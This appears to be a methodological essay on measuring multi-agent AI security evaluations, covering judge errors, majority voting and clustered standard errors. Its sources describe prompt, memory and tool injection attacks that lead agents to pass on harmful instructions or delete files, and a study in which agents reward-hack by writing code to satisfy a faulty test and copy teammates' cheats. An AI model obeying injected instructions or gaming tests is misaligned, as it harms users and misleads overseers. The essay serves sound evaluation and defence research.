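But even a steady 5% matters when few agents really fail. Let *r* be the true share of failing agents, *u* the share of real failures that the judge detects, and *v* the share of sound answers that it wrongly fails. The measured rate is then:

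measured rate = *u* × *r* + *v* × (1 − *r*)

The table assumes that the judge detects every real failure (*u* = 1) and wrongly fails 5% of sound answers (*v* = 0.05).

| True rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | – |
| 2% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 43.0% | 1.1 |

With 300 answers and a true failure rate of 2%, there are 6 real failures and 294 sound answers. The judge wrongly marks about 15 of the sound answers as failures, so more than two thirds of the failures it reports are false. At a true failure rate of 40%, there are 120 real failures and only 9 false ones.

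Solving the formula for the true rate gives (measured rate − *v*) ÷ (*u* − *v*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using both error rates to correct the measured rate and reporting a confidence interval around the result. Multiplying the measured rate by the share of flags that are right, as in the best-of-N comparison, removes false alarms but does not add back the failures that the judge missed.

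Errors by the judge can change how effective a defence appears. In INFA-Guard's memory test with GPT-4o-mini agents, the defence cut the attack success rate after round 3 from 38.3% to 6.1%, a reduction of 84%. Zhou and colleagues report no error rates in their description of the judge. If it wrongly failed 5% of sound answers and missed no real failures, the true rates would be 35.1% and 1.2%, a reduction of 97%, and most of the remaining 6.1% would be marking errors. If the judge instead missed real failures, the true rate with the defence would be higher than 6.1%.

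Comparing two runs removes part of the problem if the judge is equally accurate on both. A constant false-alarm rate cancels out in the subtraction, and the measured difference is the true difference shrunk by the factor *u* − *v*. If accuracy differs between the runs, the measured difference can have the wrong sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example where a system's true pass rate rises by two points, to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good outputs but only 87% of the new version's, so the measured pass rate falls by a quarter of a point.

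A defence could easily cause such a difference by changing how replies are worded. For example, a judge may mark the replies that GPT-4o rewrites for INFA-Guard more or less accurately than the agents' own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to publish the judge's error rates, state whether they have corrected the scores, and justify any assumption that the error rates are the same for every system compared. For the memory test, people would need to mark a sample of answers from the defended groups and a separate sample from the undefended groups.

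### The case for counting every failure

Someone who relies on a wrong answer may not care whether an attacker caused the error or the model would have made the same mistake without one. A user who receives C instead of B is equally misinformed in both cases. Outside an experiment, nobody can tell which agents are attackers or rerun the conversation without them, so the total error rate is often the only one an operator can check.

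When compared with a no-attack run, the broad count also includes damage that the count of infected agents leaves out. Suppose agent 1 starts with D and would have corrected itself to B after reading four sound answers, but the attackers persuade it to stay with D. It was never right, so it cannot count as infected, even though the attack deprived the group of a correct answer. The maths results suggest that this happens, since agents there often recovered from early mistakes.

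Counting every agent that answers wrongly, whatever the cause, can also expose harm done by a defence. A defence that cut off too many sound agents might stop the attackers' influence but also prevent useful corrections. G-Safeguard apparently avoided this with the LLaMA chain on GSM8K, where the defended group's error rate fell from 9.56% at round 0 to 5.55% after round 3. A count limited to agents that attackers had misled would not have shown that improvement.

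However, a single total counts a maths slip the same as a leaked file and doesn't show what to fix. In the CSQA chain, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o lowers the undefended rate after round 3 from 45.93% to 34.67%. Nearly two thirds of that 11.26-point gap (7.06 points) already existed at round 0, before any agent had read an attacker's message, so that part isn't evidence of greater resistance to attack.

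## Why the share of failing agents does not settle the task result

A group of agents usually gives the user one answer, which can be right even when some of the agents are wrong. The share of failing agents should therefore be reported alongside a figure for the system as a whole. Zhou and colleagues report both figures for INFA-Guard's main tests, so their results show how closely the two move together. They do not report both for the larger groups of 20 and 50 agents.

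### How INFA-Guard scores the whole system

Zhou and colleagues call their task-level figure the multi-agent system (MAS) defence success rate, or MDSR. For prompt and memory attacks, it is the share of tasks on which a majority vote gives the right answer. For tool attacks, it is the share of tasks in which most agents resist the hostile instruction. Subtracting MDSR from 100% gives a task failure rate to compare with the agent-level rate.

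The rule for tool attacks is lenient. It counts a task as defended if most agents resist, but a majority vote cannot undo an action the way it can override a wrong answer. If agent 4 sends a private file to a stranger and the other four ordinary agents refuse, the task still counts as defended.

In undefended groups running on Qwen3, 17.7% of agents were failing after round 1 of the tool attack, and MDSR was 86.7%. The published figures fit 60 tasks with five counted agents each, which would mean 53 agent failures and eight failed tasks. The eight failed tasks can contain at most 40 of those failures, so at least 13 occurred in tasks that count as defended. A defended task can contain at most two failures, so those 13 must be spread over at least seven tasks. In total, at least 15 of the 60 tasks (25%) had an agent that obeyed the attacker, nearly twice the 13.3% that count as failed.

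### What a majority vote allows

Suppose that only the five ordinary agents vote, so a task fails when three or more of them are wrong. The agent-level rate fixes the total number of wrong answers but not how they fall across tasks. If 30% of the answers to 60 tasks are wrong, the agents have given 90 wrong answers out of 300, and the number of failed tasks can be anything from zero to 30:

| How the 90 wrong answers fall | Failed tasks | Task failure rate |
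|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer on 30 tasks, two on the other 30 | 0 of 60 | 0% |
| Each agent errs independently of the others | about 10 of 60 | 16.3% |
| All five agents wrong on 18 tasks, all right on the rest | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Three agents wrong on 30 tasks, all right on the rest | 30 of 60 | 50% |

It is possible that no task fails, because each vote is still correct with two wrong answers, so 60 votes can include up to 120 wrong answers without a failure. At most 50% of tasks can fail, because each failure takes at least three wrong answers. A fourth or fifth wrong answer on the same task doesn't change the result. If the agents always agree, every failed task has five wrong answers, and the group fails exactly as often as one agent would.

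For independent errors, the task failure rate is the probability that three, four or five of the agents are wrong:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 ≈ 0.163

If five agents vote independently and each is wrong on 30% of tasks, the majority is wrong only about half as often, which is a common reason for using several agents. Voting makes the result worse once each agent is wrong more than half the time. If each is wrong on 70% of tasks, the majority is wrong on about 84%.

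The same counting works for any agent-level rate *r*. If *F* is the task failure rate, then

(5*r* − 2) ÷ 3 ≤ *F* ≤ 5*r* ÷ 3

and *F* also has to lie between 0 and 1. An agent-level rate of up to 40% is compatible with a perfect record on the tasks, and a rate of 60% or more is compatible with failing all of them. At 50%, task failure can be anywhere between 16.7% and 83.3%.

A looser limit holds for groups of any size. A majority vote fails only if at least half of the voters are wrong, so the task failure rate cannot exceed twice the agent-level rate, provided that both figures cover the same agents. On multiple-choice questions, wrong voters may also split between different wrong answers and leave the correct one with the most votes. This can only reduce the number of failed tasks, so both upper limits still hold.

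INFA-Guard's test groups behaved more like a single agent than like five independent ones. When undefended GPT-4o-mini groups answered MMLU questions, 29.0% of agents were wrong after round 1 and 28.3% of tasks failed. If the agents had made errors independently at that rate, 15% of tasks would have failed. Zhou and colleagues report both rates for undefended groups in each of 30 combinations of five tests, two models and three rounds. The two rates differ by less than six percentage points in 29 of them.

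The agent-level rate was a good stand-in for task failure in those runs because agents tended to fail on the same tasks. That overlap also means that 300 answers carry less information than 300 independent observations would.

### Three defences with nearly the same agent-level rate

The match breaks down for two of the defences that Zhou and colleagues compare with INFA-Guard. One of them, Challenger, has agents question each other's outputs. The other, Inspector, adds a reviewer that corrects the agents' messages. These are the results on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini after round 1, with the highest task failure rate that five voters could produce:

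| Defence | Failing agents | Task success | Task failure | Highest possible task failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% | 48.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 16.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| Challenger | 16.5% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 27.5% |
| Inspector | 15.5% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 25.8% |

The three defences have about the same share of failing agents, with Inspector's slightly lower, and each nearly halves the share seen without a defence. INFA-Guard's task success rate is 15 points higher than Challenger's and 19 points higher than Inspector's, and both Challenger and Inspector have lower task success than a system with no defence.

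The figures for those two defences also exceed the limit for five voters. Challenger's figures are just possible with a larger group. With eight voters and ties counted as failures, for example, an agent-level rate of 16.5% allows a task failure rate of up to 33%. Inspector's two rates cannot describe the same answers by the same agents under a majority vote, whatever the group size, because its task failure rate of 35.7% is more than twice its agent-level rate of 15.5%.

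One possible reason is that the attackers vote but do not count towards the agent-level rate. In the example with eight agents, three attackers who answer C need to persuade only two ordinary agents to win the vote five to three. At Inspector's agent-level rate, up to 38.8% of tasks could then fail.

The results for the undefended groups limit this explanation. Their rates correspond to 87 wrong answers out of 300 and 17 failed tasks out of 60. If a task needed more than half of all eight votes to pass, one wrong answer from an ordinary agent would make it fail. But five ordinary agents can give at most 85 wrong answers across 17 tasks, so at least one more task should have failed. A rule that lets tied votes pass would still fit these results.

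Unreadable answers are another possible explanation. The scoring may leave them out of the agent-level rate but count them as votes against the right answer. Challenger's task success of 68.3% means that 19 of 60 tasks failed, which required at least 57 of the 300 answers to be wrong or missing. Its agent-level rate of 16.5% does not match any whole number of answers out of 300, but it does match 48 out of 291. That would leave nine unreadable answers, which together with the 48 wrong ones would make up the required 57.

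So nine missing answers would be just enough if every failed task had exactly three agents wrong or missing. If the errors were more concentrated, more answers would have to be missing. For Inspector, at least 7% of the answers would have to be unreadable, by the same reasoning.

The two rates may also come from different samples. Inspector's task success of 64.3% fits 36 out of 56 tasks but no whole number out of 60, since 38 successes would give 63.3% and 39 would give 65.0%. On CSQA, Inspector's rates of 69.2% and 73.1% fit 36 and 38 out of 52. Some of its runs apparently produced no usable result, and the agent-level rate may include answers from runs that the task-level rate leaves out.

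Finally, Inspector's reviewer corrects messages, so the agent-level rate might be based on the corrected versions while the vote uses the originals. Checking the vote-tallying script in the code that Zhou and colleagues released would settle which of these explanations is right.

Only seven of the 240 pairs of agent-level and task-level rates in Zhou and colleagues' tables exceed the limit for five voters, four for Challenger and three for Inspector. These pairs do not affect the comparison of INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard or with no defence, but any claimed margin of INFA-Guard over Challenger or Inspector depends heavily on which of the two rates one uses.

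### When one agent decides the outcome

A majority vote gives every agent the same weight, but many working systems do not vote. For example, one agent reads web pages, another plans and a third runs commands. The result then depends on what the agent that runs commands does.

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured attacks on systems of this kind built with three frameworks, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. In each system, an entry agent read outside material, and a separate agent could change files and run commands. The second agent took instructions only from other agents, so attackers could not reach it directly. An attack on the whole system succeeded only if this second agent carried out the attackers' instruction. Across five layouts and three models, between 40% and 78% of attacks succeeded.

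Liang and colleagues also report how often the entry agent passed on the attackers' instruction, which ranged from 56% to 94%. They call both figures the attack success rate. For Magentic-One on GPT-4o, the entry agent passed on harmful instructions in 64% of runs on average, and the executing agent obeyed them in 46%. If the two averages cover the same runs, more than a quarter of the attacks that got past the entry agent stopped later in the system.

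The share of failing agents does not show whether a harmful action was carried out. In one LangManus system that the paper describes, instructions pass from a browser agent to a supervisor, then to a planner, and then to a file manager. If the first three agents pass on an instruction to delete a file and the file manager refuses, the file is not deleted, but 75% of the agents have failed if passing on the instruction counts as a failure. If only the file manager fails, by deleting a file without being told to, the rate is 25% even though the file has been deleted.

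Two of the earlier attacks that Liang and colleagues tried succeeded against single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts, but never made any of the three multi-agent systems perform a harmful action such as deleting a file. In the LangManus system, one of these attacks planted its instruction in the browser agent, but the instruction got no further. The drop to zero is partly due to a change in how success was counted. Clicking a malicious pop-up or giving a wrong output counted as success against a single agent, while an attack on a multi-agent system counted only if the system carried out the harmful action.

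### When removing an agent breaks the task

When agents have different roles, the effect of a defence on the task also depends on which agent it isolates. Isolating one of eight agents that all answer the same question leaves seven answers, but isolating the only agent that can look things up may leave the others without the information they need.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question asking which country the writer of *The Lord of the Rings* was born in. Without an attack, one agent identifies the writer as J. R. R. Tolkien, a second finds that he was born in Bloemfontein, and a third works out that Bloemfontein is in South Africa. The attackers plant a false record saying that Tolkien was born in England, and the second agent passes it on. A defence that isolates this agent stops the false claim, but the third agent then has no birthplace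 to work from, so the user gets no answer even though no agent has stated anything false.

Xu and colleagues ran tests with five agents on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each agent had a separate job: picking out the people and places in the question, retrieving documents, selecting evidence, reasoning through the intermediate steps or writing the final answer. The attackers planted false information in agents' memories. The defences G-Safeguard and BlindGuard isolated suspected agents. The paper's own defence, AcMAS, instead monitors the numerical activity inside each agent's language model. When that activity looks abnormal, AcMAS shifts it towards its usual pattern and has the agent answer again, so the agent can continue its work.

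| HotPotQA condition | Attack success rate | Task completion rate | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 0.88 | – | 4.4% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 0.15 | 0.68 | 35.5% |
| Attack, BlindGuard | 0.33 | 0.66 | 33.2% |
| Attack, AcMAS | 0.05 | 0.96 | 61.9% |

Xu and colleagues describe task completion as dropping from 0.96 to 0.68 with G-Safeguard and to 0.66 with BlindGuard. The 0.96 is the rate with AcMAS running, however, so the drop is the difference between two kinds of defence and not between a defended and an undefended system. A separate experiment isolates the effect better. Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector but had it isolate the agents it flagged instead of correcting them, and completion fell from 0.98 to 0.68. (The modified version's completion and attack success rates match G-Safeguard's to two decimal places, which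 is odd, because G-Safeguard's detector was much less accurate.)

A task counts as complete if the system produces any final output, right or wrong, so the accuracy figures are more informative. They are also more favourable to isolation. G-Safeguard raised the share of exactly right answers from 4.4% with no defence to 35.5%, still far below the 62.1% that the system reached without an attack.

Missing outputs explain only part of that shortfall. Assuming unfinished tasks were scored as wrong, the G-Safeguard groups gave exactly right answers on about 52% of the tasks they finished. The remaining agents evidently had less to work with, even when they produced an answer.

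About a third of the tasks produced no output, even though the attack success rate of 0.15 suggests that G-Safeguard stopped most of the attacks. On CSQA and GSM8K, groups protected by G-Safeguard kept nearly four fifths of their normal accuracy, compared with 57% on HotPotQA. The attack also differed (hidden instructions instead of planted memories), so the specialised roles may not explain the whole difference.

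### Teams in which no agent misbehaves

A system can also do harm when there is no attacker and no agent has been misled. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All members of a team ran on the same Anthropic model and worked towards the same goals.

In one task, teams and single agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 each, that costs $108,000, or $1,080 per test patient. Each team or single agent therefore had to choose between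 missing too many sepsis cases and exceeding the cost limit.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 points on Opus 4.6, but only about five points on Opus 4.1 and one point on Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had run the complete program on real patient records, noticed that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often on Mythos Preview. Each programmer had one module to write, and some who saw the harm decided it was outside their part of the job.

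Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. This is an association, not a proven cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the work to teams or single agents but only observed which of them ran tests.

The explanation also fits much less well on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Single agents scored 12.4 points higher on safety, and the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at three points.

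Counting malicious or wrong agents could easily reveal nothing unusual in such a team. Each programmer may have delivered a module that did what the project manager asked for. The problem was that nobody checked how the modules worked together, which is not an error in any one agent's output.

Counting the agents that failed to check would not settle the task result either, because one careful agent can be enough. In one version of the experiment, the project manager made a single programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code. That programmer could keep the team safe even if the other eight members never ran the complete program.

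Combining this safety lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably. On the sepsis task, the combination raised the team's score by 31.8 points, putting it above the single agent's score. Having agents review each other's work involved more agents in checking but did not reliably close the gap.

### Spread that has not yet changed the vote

Task success can in turn miss an attack that is still spreading. In the memory attack on undefended Qwen3 groups, Zhou and colleagues' percentages correspond to these counts:

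| After round | Wrong answers, of 300 | Failed tasks, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 13 |
| 2 | 102 | 17 |
| 3 | 132 | 28 |

Between rounds 1 and 2, the number of wrong answers rose by half, but only four more tasks failed. The final answers alone would have shown only a drop in task success from 78.3% to 71.7%. In round 3, the number of wrong answers rose slightly less than it had in round 2, yet 11 more tasks failed and task success fell to 53.3%.

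If the same five agents voted on every task, the 17 tasks that failed after round 2 could account for at most 85 of the 102 wrong answers in the agent count. At least 17 wrong answers were therefore on tasks that the majority still got right. If two of the five agents are already wrong on a task, one more switching to a wrong answer makes the task fail, whereas a task that all five agents get right still succeeds after two switch.

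Readers cannot tell from the published totals whether the tasks that failed in round 3 were the ones with a wrong minority in round 2. To show this, researchers would need to publish the number of wrong agents on each task in each round. Readers could then calculate both the agent-level rate and the majority-vote result from the same counts, and easily check figures such as Inspector's.

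## How many independent observations there are

An agent-level rate based on 300 answers is less precise than one based on 300 independent answers, because the agents answer in groups. The members of a group face the same question, read each other's messages and usually run on the same model. When one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, so another agent on the same question adds less information than a new question would.

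Some of this resemblance exists before the agents communicate, because a question that is hard for one copy of a model is hard for the other copies. Attackers increase it by arguing to the whole group for the same wrong answer. Discussion increases it even without attackers, as it did in Batra and colleagues' experiments.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho). For outcomes that are either right or wrong, it is:

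ρ = (*b* − *r*²) ÷ (*r* × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the agent-level failure rate, and *b* is the probability that two agents picked at random from the same task both fail. ρ is 0 if agents fail independently (*b* = *r*²) and 1 if agents on the same task always have the same outcome (*b* = *r*). At a failure rate of 23.3%, two agents would both fail on 5.4% of tasks if they failed independently, on 14.4% if ρ were 0.5, and on 23.3% if they always had the same outcome.

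The design effect turns this correlation into a loss of precision. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of *r*(1 − *r*). The number of wrong answers among *m* agents on one task has *m* of these variances, plus a covariance of ρ*r*(1 − *r*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing the total by *m* × *r*(1 − *r*), which is what independent agents would give, leaves:

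design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of counted agents per task. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The formula assumes that every task has the same number of counted agents and that tasks are independent of each other.

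### What 300 answers are worth

INFA-Guard's tests seem to have used 60 tasks with five counted agents each, or 300 answers per rate. This is an inference from how the reported rates are rounded, since Zhou and colleagues do not state the number of tasks. Of the 60 agent-level rates they report for undefended groups and for INFA-Guard, 48 match a whole number of answers out of 300, compared with about 18 expected by chance. The other 12 include all three rates for undefended GPT-4o-mini groups under tool attack. The first, 37.5%, would require 112.5 wrong answers.

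With GPT-4o-mini agents on CSQA, INFA-Guard's rate after round 3 was 23.3%, or 70 wrong answers out of 300. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*), where *r* is the rate and *n* is the number of independent observations. With *n* = 300, the margin is ±4.8 points. If agents on the same task always agree, the correct *n* is 60, and the margin is ±10.7 points.

| ρ | Design effect (*m* = 5) | Effective sample size | Margin for a rate of 23.3% |
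|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 214 | ±5.7 points |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 150 | ±6.8 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 100 | ±8.3 points |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 75 | ±9.6 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 60 | ±10.7 points |

The published results suggest that INFA-Guard's groups were near the bottom of this table. If the five agents always agree, the agent-level failure rate and the task success rate add up to 100%. After round 3, Zhou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o-mini do exactly that on three tests:

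| Test | Failing agents | Task success | Wrong answers, of 300 | Failed tasks, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 23.3% | 76.7% | 70 | 14 |
| MMLU | 15.0% | 85.0% | 45 | 9 |
| GSM8K | 6.7% | 93.3% | 20 | 4 |

If the agents had made errors independently at these rates, the majority vote would have failed on far fewer tasks: about five on CSQA, one or two on MMLU and probably none on GSM8K.

The totals do not quite prove that the agents agreed. On CSQA, the 14 failed tasks need only three wrong answers each, or 42 in total. The other 28 wrong answers could be spread, one per task, over tasks that the majority got right. The design effect would then be about 1.35 and the margin ±5.6 points, so the published totals only show that the margin is between ±5.6 and ±10.7 points. Near-total agreement is a simpler explanation, because otherwise the number of stray errors on successful tasks would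 have to equal the number of right answers on failed tasks in all three tests for the two rates to add up to 100%.

Agents agreed less fully elsewhere. In the memory attack on undefended Qwen3 groups, at least 17 of the 102 wrong answers after round 2 did not change the vote. The design effect there was at most about 4.2 if the same five agents voted.

A correlation this high would be unusual for ordinary test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports results from Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems that each appear in ten languages. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, was 1.88 times as large when the calculation allowed for related questions as when it did not. That corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of roughly 0.28. Five agents who discuss one question in one language have more reason to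 agree than a single model answering translations separately.

The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, where many reading questions share a passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, which also groups its questions by passage. The correlation therefore has to be measured separately in each test.

### Five questions and 80 agents

The design effect grows with the size of the group, so it matters most in tests with many agents. In Wang and colleagues' test of G-Safeguard on groups of 20 to 80 agents, half of the agents in the undefended 65-agent system were failing after round 3, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 80-agent system.

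The percentages suggest that each system answered about five questions. The 50-agent system's rates all match whole numbers out of 200, and the 65-agent system's all match whole numbers out of 260. These totals equal five questions multiplied by 40 and 52 counted agents, which would leave 10 and 13 attackers out of the count. The same pattern gives:

| Agents in the system | Counted agents (inferred) | Answers to five questions | Failing at round 0 | Failing after round 3 |
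|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75 | 0% | 25.93% |
| 35 | 27 | 135 | 0% | 26.66% |
| 50 | 40 | 200 | 0% | 23.00% |
| 65 | 52 | 260 | 9.62% | 50.77% |
| 80 | 64 | 320 | 0.31% | 22.81% |

Wang and colleagues report 40 rates for these systems, half with the defence and half without. Eleven are zero and would fit any total. Twenty-five of the other 29 match the totals in the table, counting two that are off by 0.01. The four that do not match include the 25.93% for 20 agents.

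Four questions per system, with every agent counted, would also fit the three largest systems, since 4 × 65 is 260 and 4 × 80 is 320. It would not fit the two smaller ones, and it would include the attackers in counts that start at or near zero. Ten questions per system would fit too, but then all eight counts for the 65-agent system would have to be even. The 800 samples the paper mentions are the conversations used to train the detector.

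Each of the five questions makes up 20% of the result. The 65-agent system's final rate corresponds to 132 wrong answers, which would result if all 52 counted agents were wrong on two questions and 28 were wrong on a third. The 80-agent system had 73 wrong answers, which would result if all 64 counted agents were wrong on one question and there were nine errors on the others. The gap between the two systems could therefore be due to one or two questions.

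The 65-agent system also seems to have received at least one harder question. Twenty-five of its answers were already wrong at round 0, compared with one in the 80-agent system and none in the other three. All 25 could be errors on one question that nearly half of the agents got wrong on their own. An attacker arguing for a wrong answer would probably succeed more easily on such a question, so the system may have looked vulnerable because of the question it received.

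Treating all the answers as independent would hide this possibility. The difference between 50.77% and 22.81% is 28 points, and the margin on it would be only ±7.6 points. With ρ at 0.1, the 260 answers are worth about 43 independent ones and the margin rises to roughly ±20 points. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth about ten, and the margin of around ±41 points is larger than the difference itself. (At such small sample sizes the usual formula is only a rough guide.)

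Adding agents raises the effective sample size only up to a limit, which is the number of questions divided by ρ. With five questions and a ρ of 0.5, the agents' answers are equivalent to at most ten independent answers, however many agents the system has.

The results support Wang and colleagues' main claim for this test, that G-Safeguard carries over to larger systems, better than they support any ranking of the sizes. The defence lowered the final rate in all five systems, by between 19.5 and 39.2 points. The reduction was largest in the 65-agent system, but there was more damage to prevent there, so this doesn't show that the defence works particularly well with 65 agents.

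Similar caution applies to Zhou and colleagues' test with 50 agents. The failure rate with INFA-Guard fell from 10.2% after round 1 to 9.2% after round 3, which they describe as a "self-healing" capability. In a group of 50, one percentage point is an average of half an agent per task. If the test had 20 tasks, a single conversation in which ten agents recovered would account for the whole change.

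Sample sizes also seem to vary within Wang and colleagues' eight-agent tests. On CSQA, the rates for GPT-4o agents are consistent with 30 questions in the tree layout but only 21 in the star, counting five agents in each. This would explain why the two layouts' error rates differed so much before any discussion. If agents always agreed on a question, the margins on the rates after round 3 would be about ±17 points for the tree and ±21 for the star, so we can't tell from these runs which layout is more vulnerable.

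### Twenty thousand agents, twelve networks

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a much larger study, measured dependence between agents directly because its subject was how a behaviour spreads from agent to agent. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents on six commercial models, and each was preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed the design, sample size and analysis beforehand.

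The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade. Working alone, agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

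To study how cheating spreads on a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, which left 191 agents to observe. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

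The total of 20,111 is larger than the number of separate agents, because an agent that works for several rounds counts once in each round. Of the total, 9,167 observations come from the networks, which had 2,292 agents observed over four rounds. An agent that cheats in round 2 and keeps the same code in rounds 3 and 4 adds three cases of cheating, and it may give its neighbours three chances to copy it.

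The number of networks behind each comparison is smaller still. Vaid gives 764 agents for each bar in the chart that compares networks with and without warnings from honest agents, which fits four networks of 191 agents. The 3,055 observations on the second problem likewise fit four such networks over four rounds, with one observation missing. No agent cheated on that problem, while cheating spread to 30% of agents on the other. The choice of problem therefore made a large difference, and the experiment included only two problems.

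With 191 agents per network, even a weak correlation between agents in the same network greatly reduces the effective sample size. If ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be 10.5, and the 764 agents would provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. The margin of error on the 30% figure would grow from ±3.2 to ±10.5 percentage points. The finding that warnings kept cheating to 12% would still hold at that ρ, but it would be borderline at a ρ of 0.1.

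Vaid also compared two layouts. Cheating reached 34% of agents where the links were random and 26% where they were clustered, meaning that each agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. These figures average 30%, the rate without warnings, so each probably comes from two networks. There are only six ways to choose which two of four networks have random links, so even if the layout had no effect, both random networks would come out above both clustered ones, or both below, one time in three. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect this difference.

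The analysis accounts for some kinds of dependence more fully than others. Within each experiment, Vaid used Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel tests, which compare conditions separately on each programming problem and then combine the results. This keeps differences in difficulty between problems from being mistaken for an effect of the condition. To pool the experiments, Vaid fitted a mixed model, which estimates a separate baseline level of cheating for each problem and for each combination of experiment and AI model.

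As the paper describes them, neither method includes a term for an agent's network. The error bars in the charts are Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions and treat every agent as an independent observation. Separate baselines also do not let the influence of an accepted cheat vary by problem, although the contrast between the two network problems suggests that it can vary a lot.

The evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating depends more on the smaller experiments than on the networks, and the smaller experiments avoid much of the difficulty. In many of them, Vaid wrote the shared record in advance and changed one feature of it between conditions. The agents worked in separate sessions and never influenced each other. Most conditions had 84 agents, six on each of 14 problems. Those 84 separate sessions can be more informative about the effect of a label or a warning than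 several hundred agents in four networks.

### Treating the task or the network as the unit

When agents influence each other, the simplest remedy is to calculate the share of failing agents for each task and base the standard error on how much those shares vary between tasks. This doesn't require an estimate of ρ. With 60 tasks and five agents per task, there are 60 shares, each between 0 and 1. If agents on the same task always have the same outcome, every share is 0 or 1 and the margin is close to ±10.7 points. If they fail independently, the shares vary less and the margin shrinks towards ±4.8 points.

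When a single model answers each question several times, Miller likewise recommends averaging the scores for each question and then computing the standard error across questions. For questions that come in groups, Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that starts from the ordinary variance and adds the product of the deviations from the mean for every pair of answers in the same group. Two wrong answers on the same task add a positive product, and a wrong answer paired with a right one adds a negative product. When the groups are the same size, the result amounts to the ordinary variance multiplied by the design effect.

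A researcher can do the same by resampling on a computer. The researcher draws 60 tasks at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keeps all five agents' answers for each task drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of rates, and the middle 95% form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Treating five agents that always agree as independent makes the standard error 55% too small.

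The unit should be the largest group within which outcomes can affect each other or share a cause. In Vaid's networks, that is the whole network, or the programming problem if several networks work on the same one. Repeated rounds of the same network belong to the same unit. None of these methods works well with very few units, because five questions or four networks give little basis for estimating how much questions or networks vary.

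A mixed model is an alternative to Miller's formula when there are many groups. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a mixed model with a separate baseline for each group matches the formula if members resemble each other equally in every group. If members agree much more in some groups than in others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model applies one average level of agreement to all groups. Agent groups may well differ in this way, since only some questions split a group.

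### Comparing defences on the same tasks

Large effects are still detectable after these corrections. On CSQA with GPT-4o-mini, 59.3% of agents were failing after round 3 without a defence and 23.3% with INFA-Guard. The difference is 36 points, and its margin of error would be about ±16 points even if agents on the same task always agreed.

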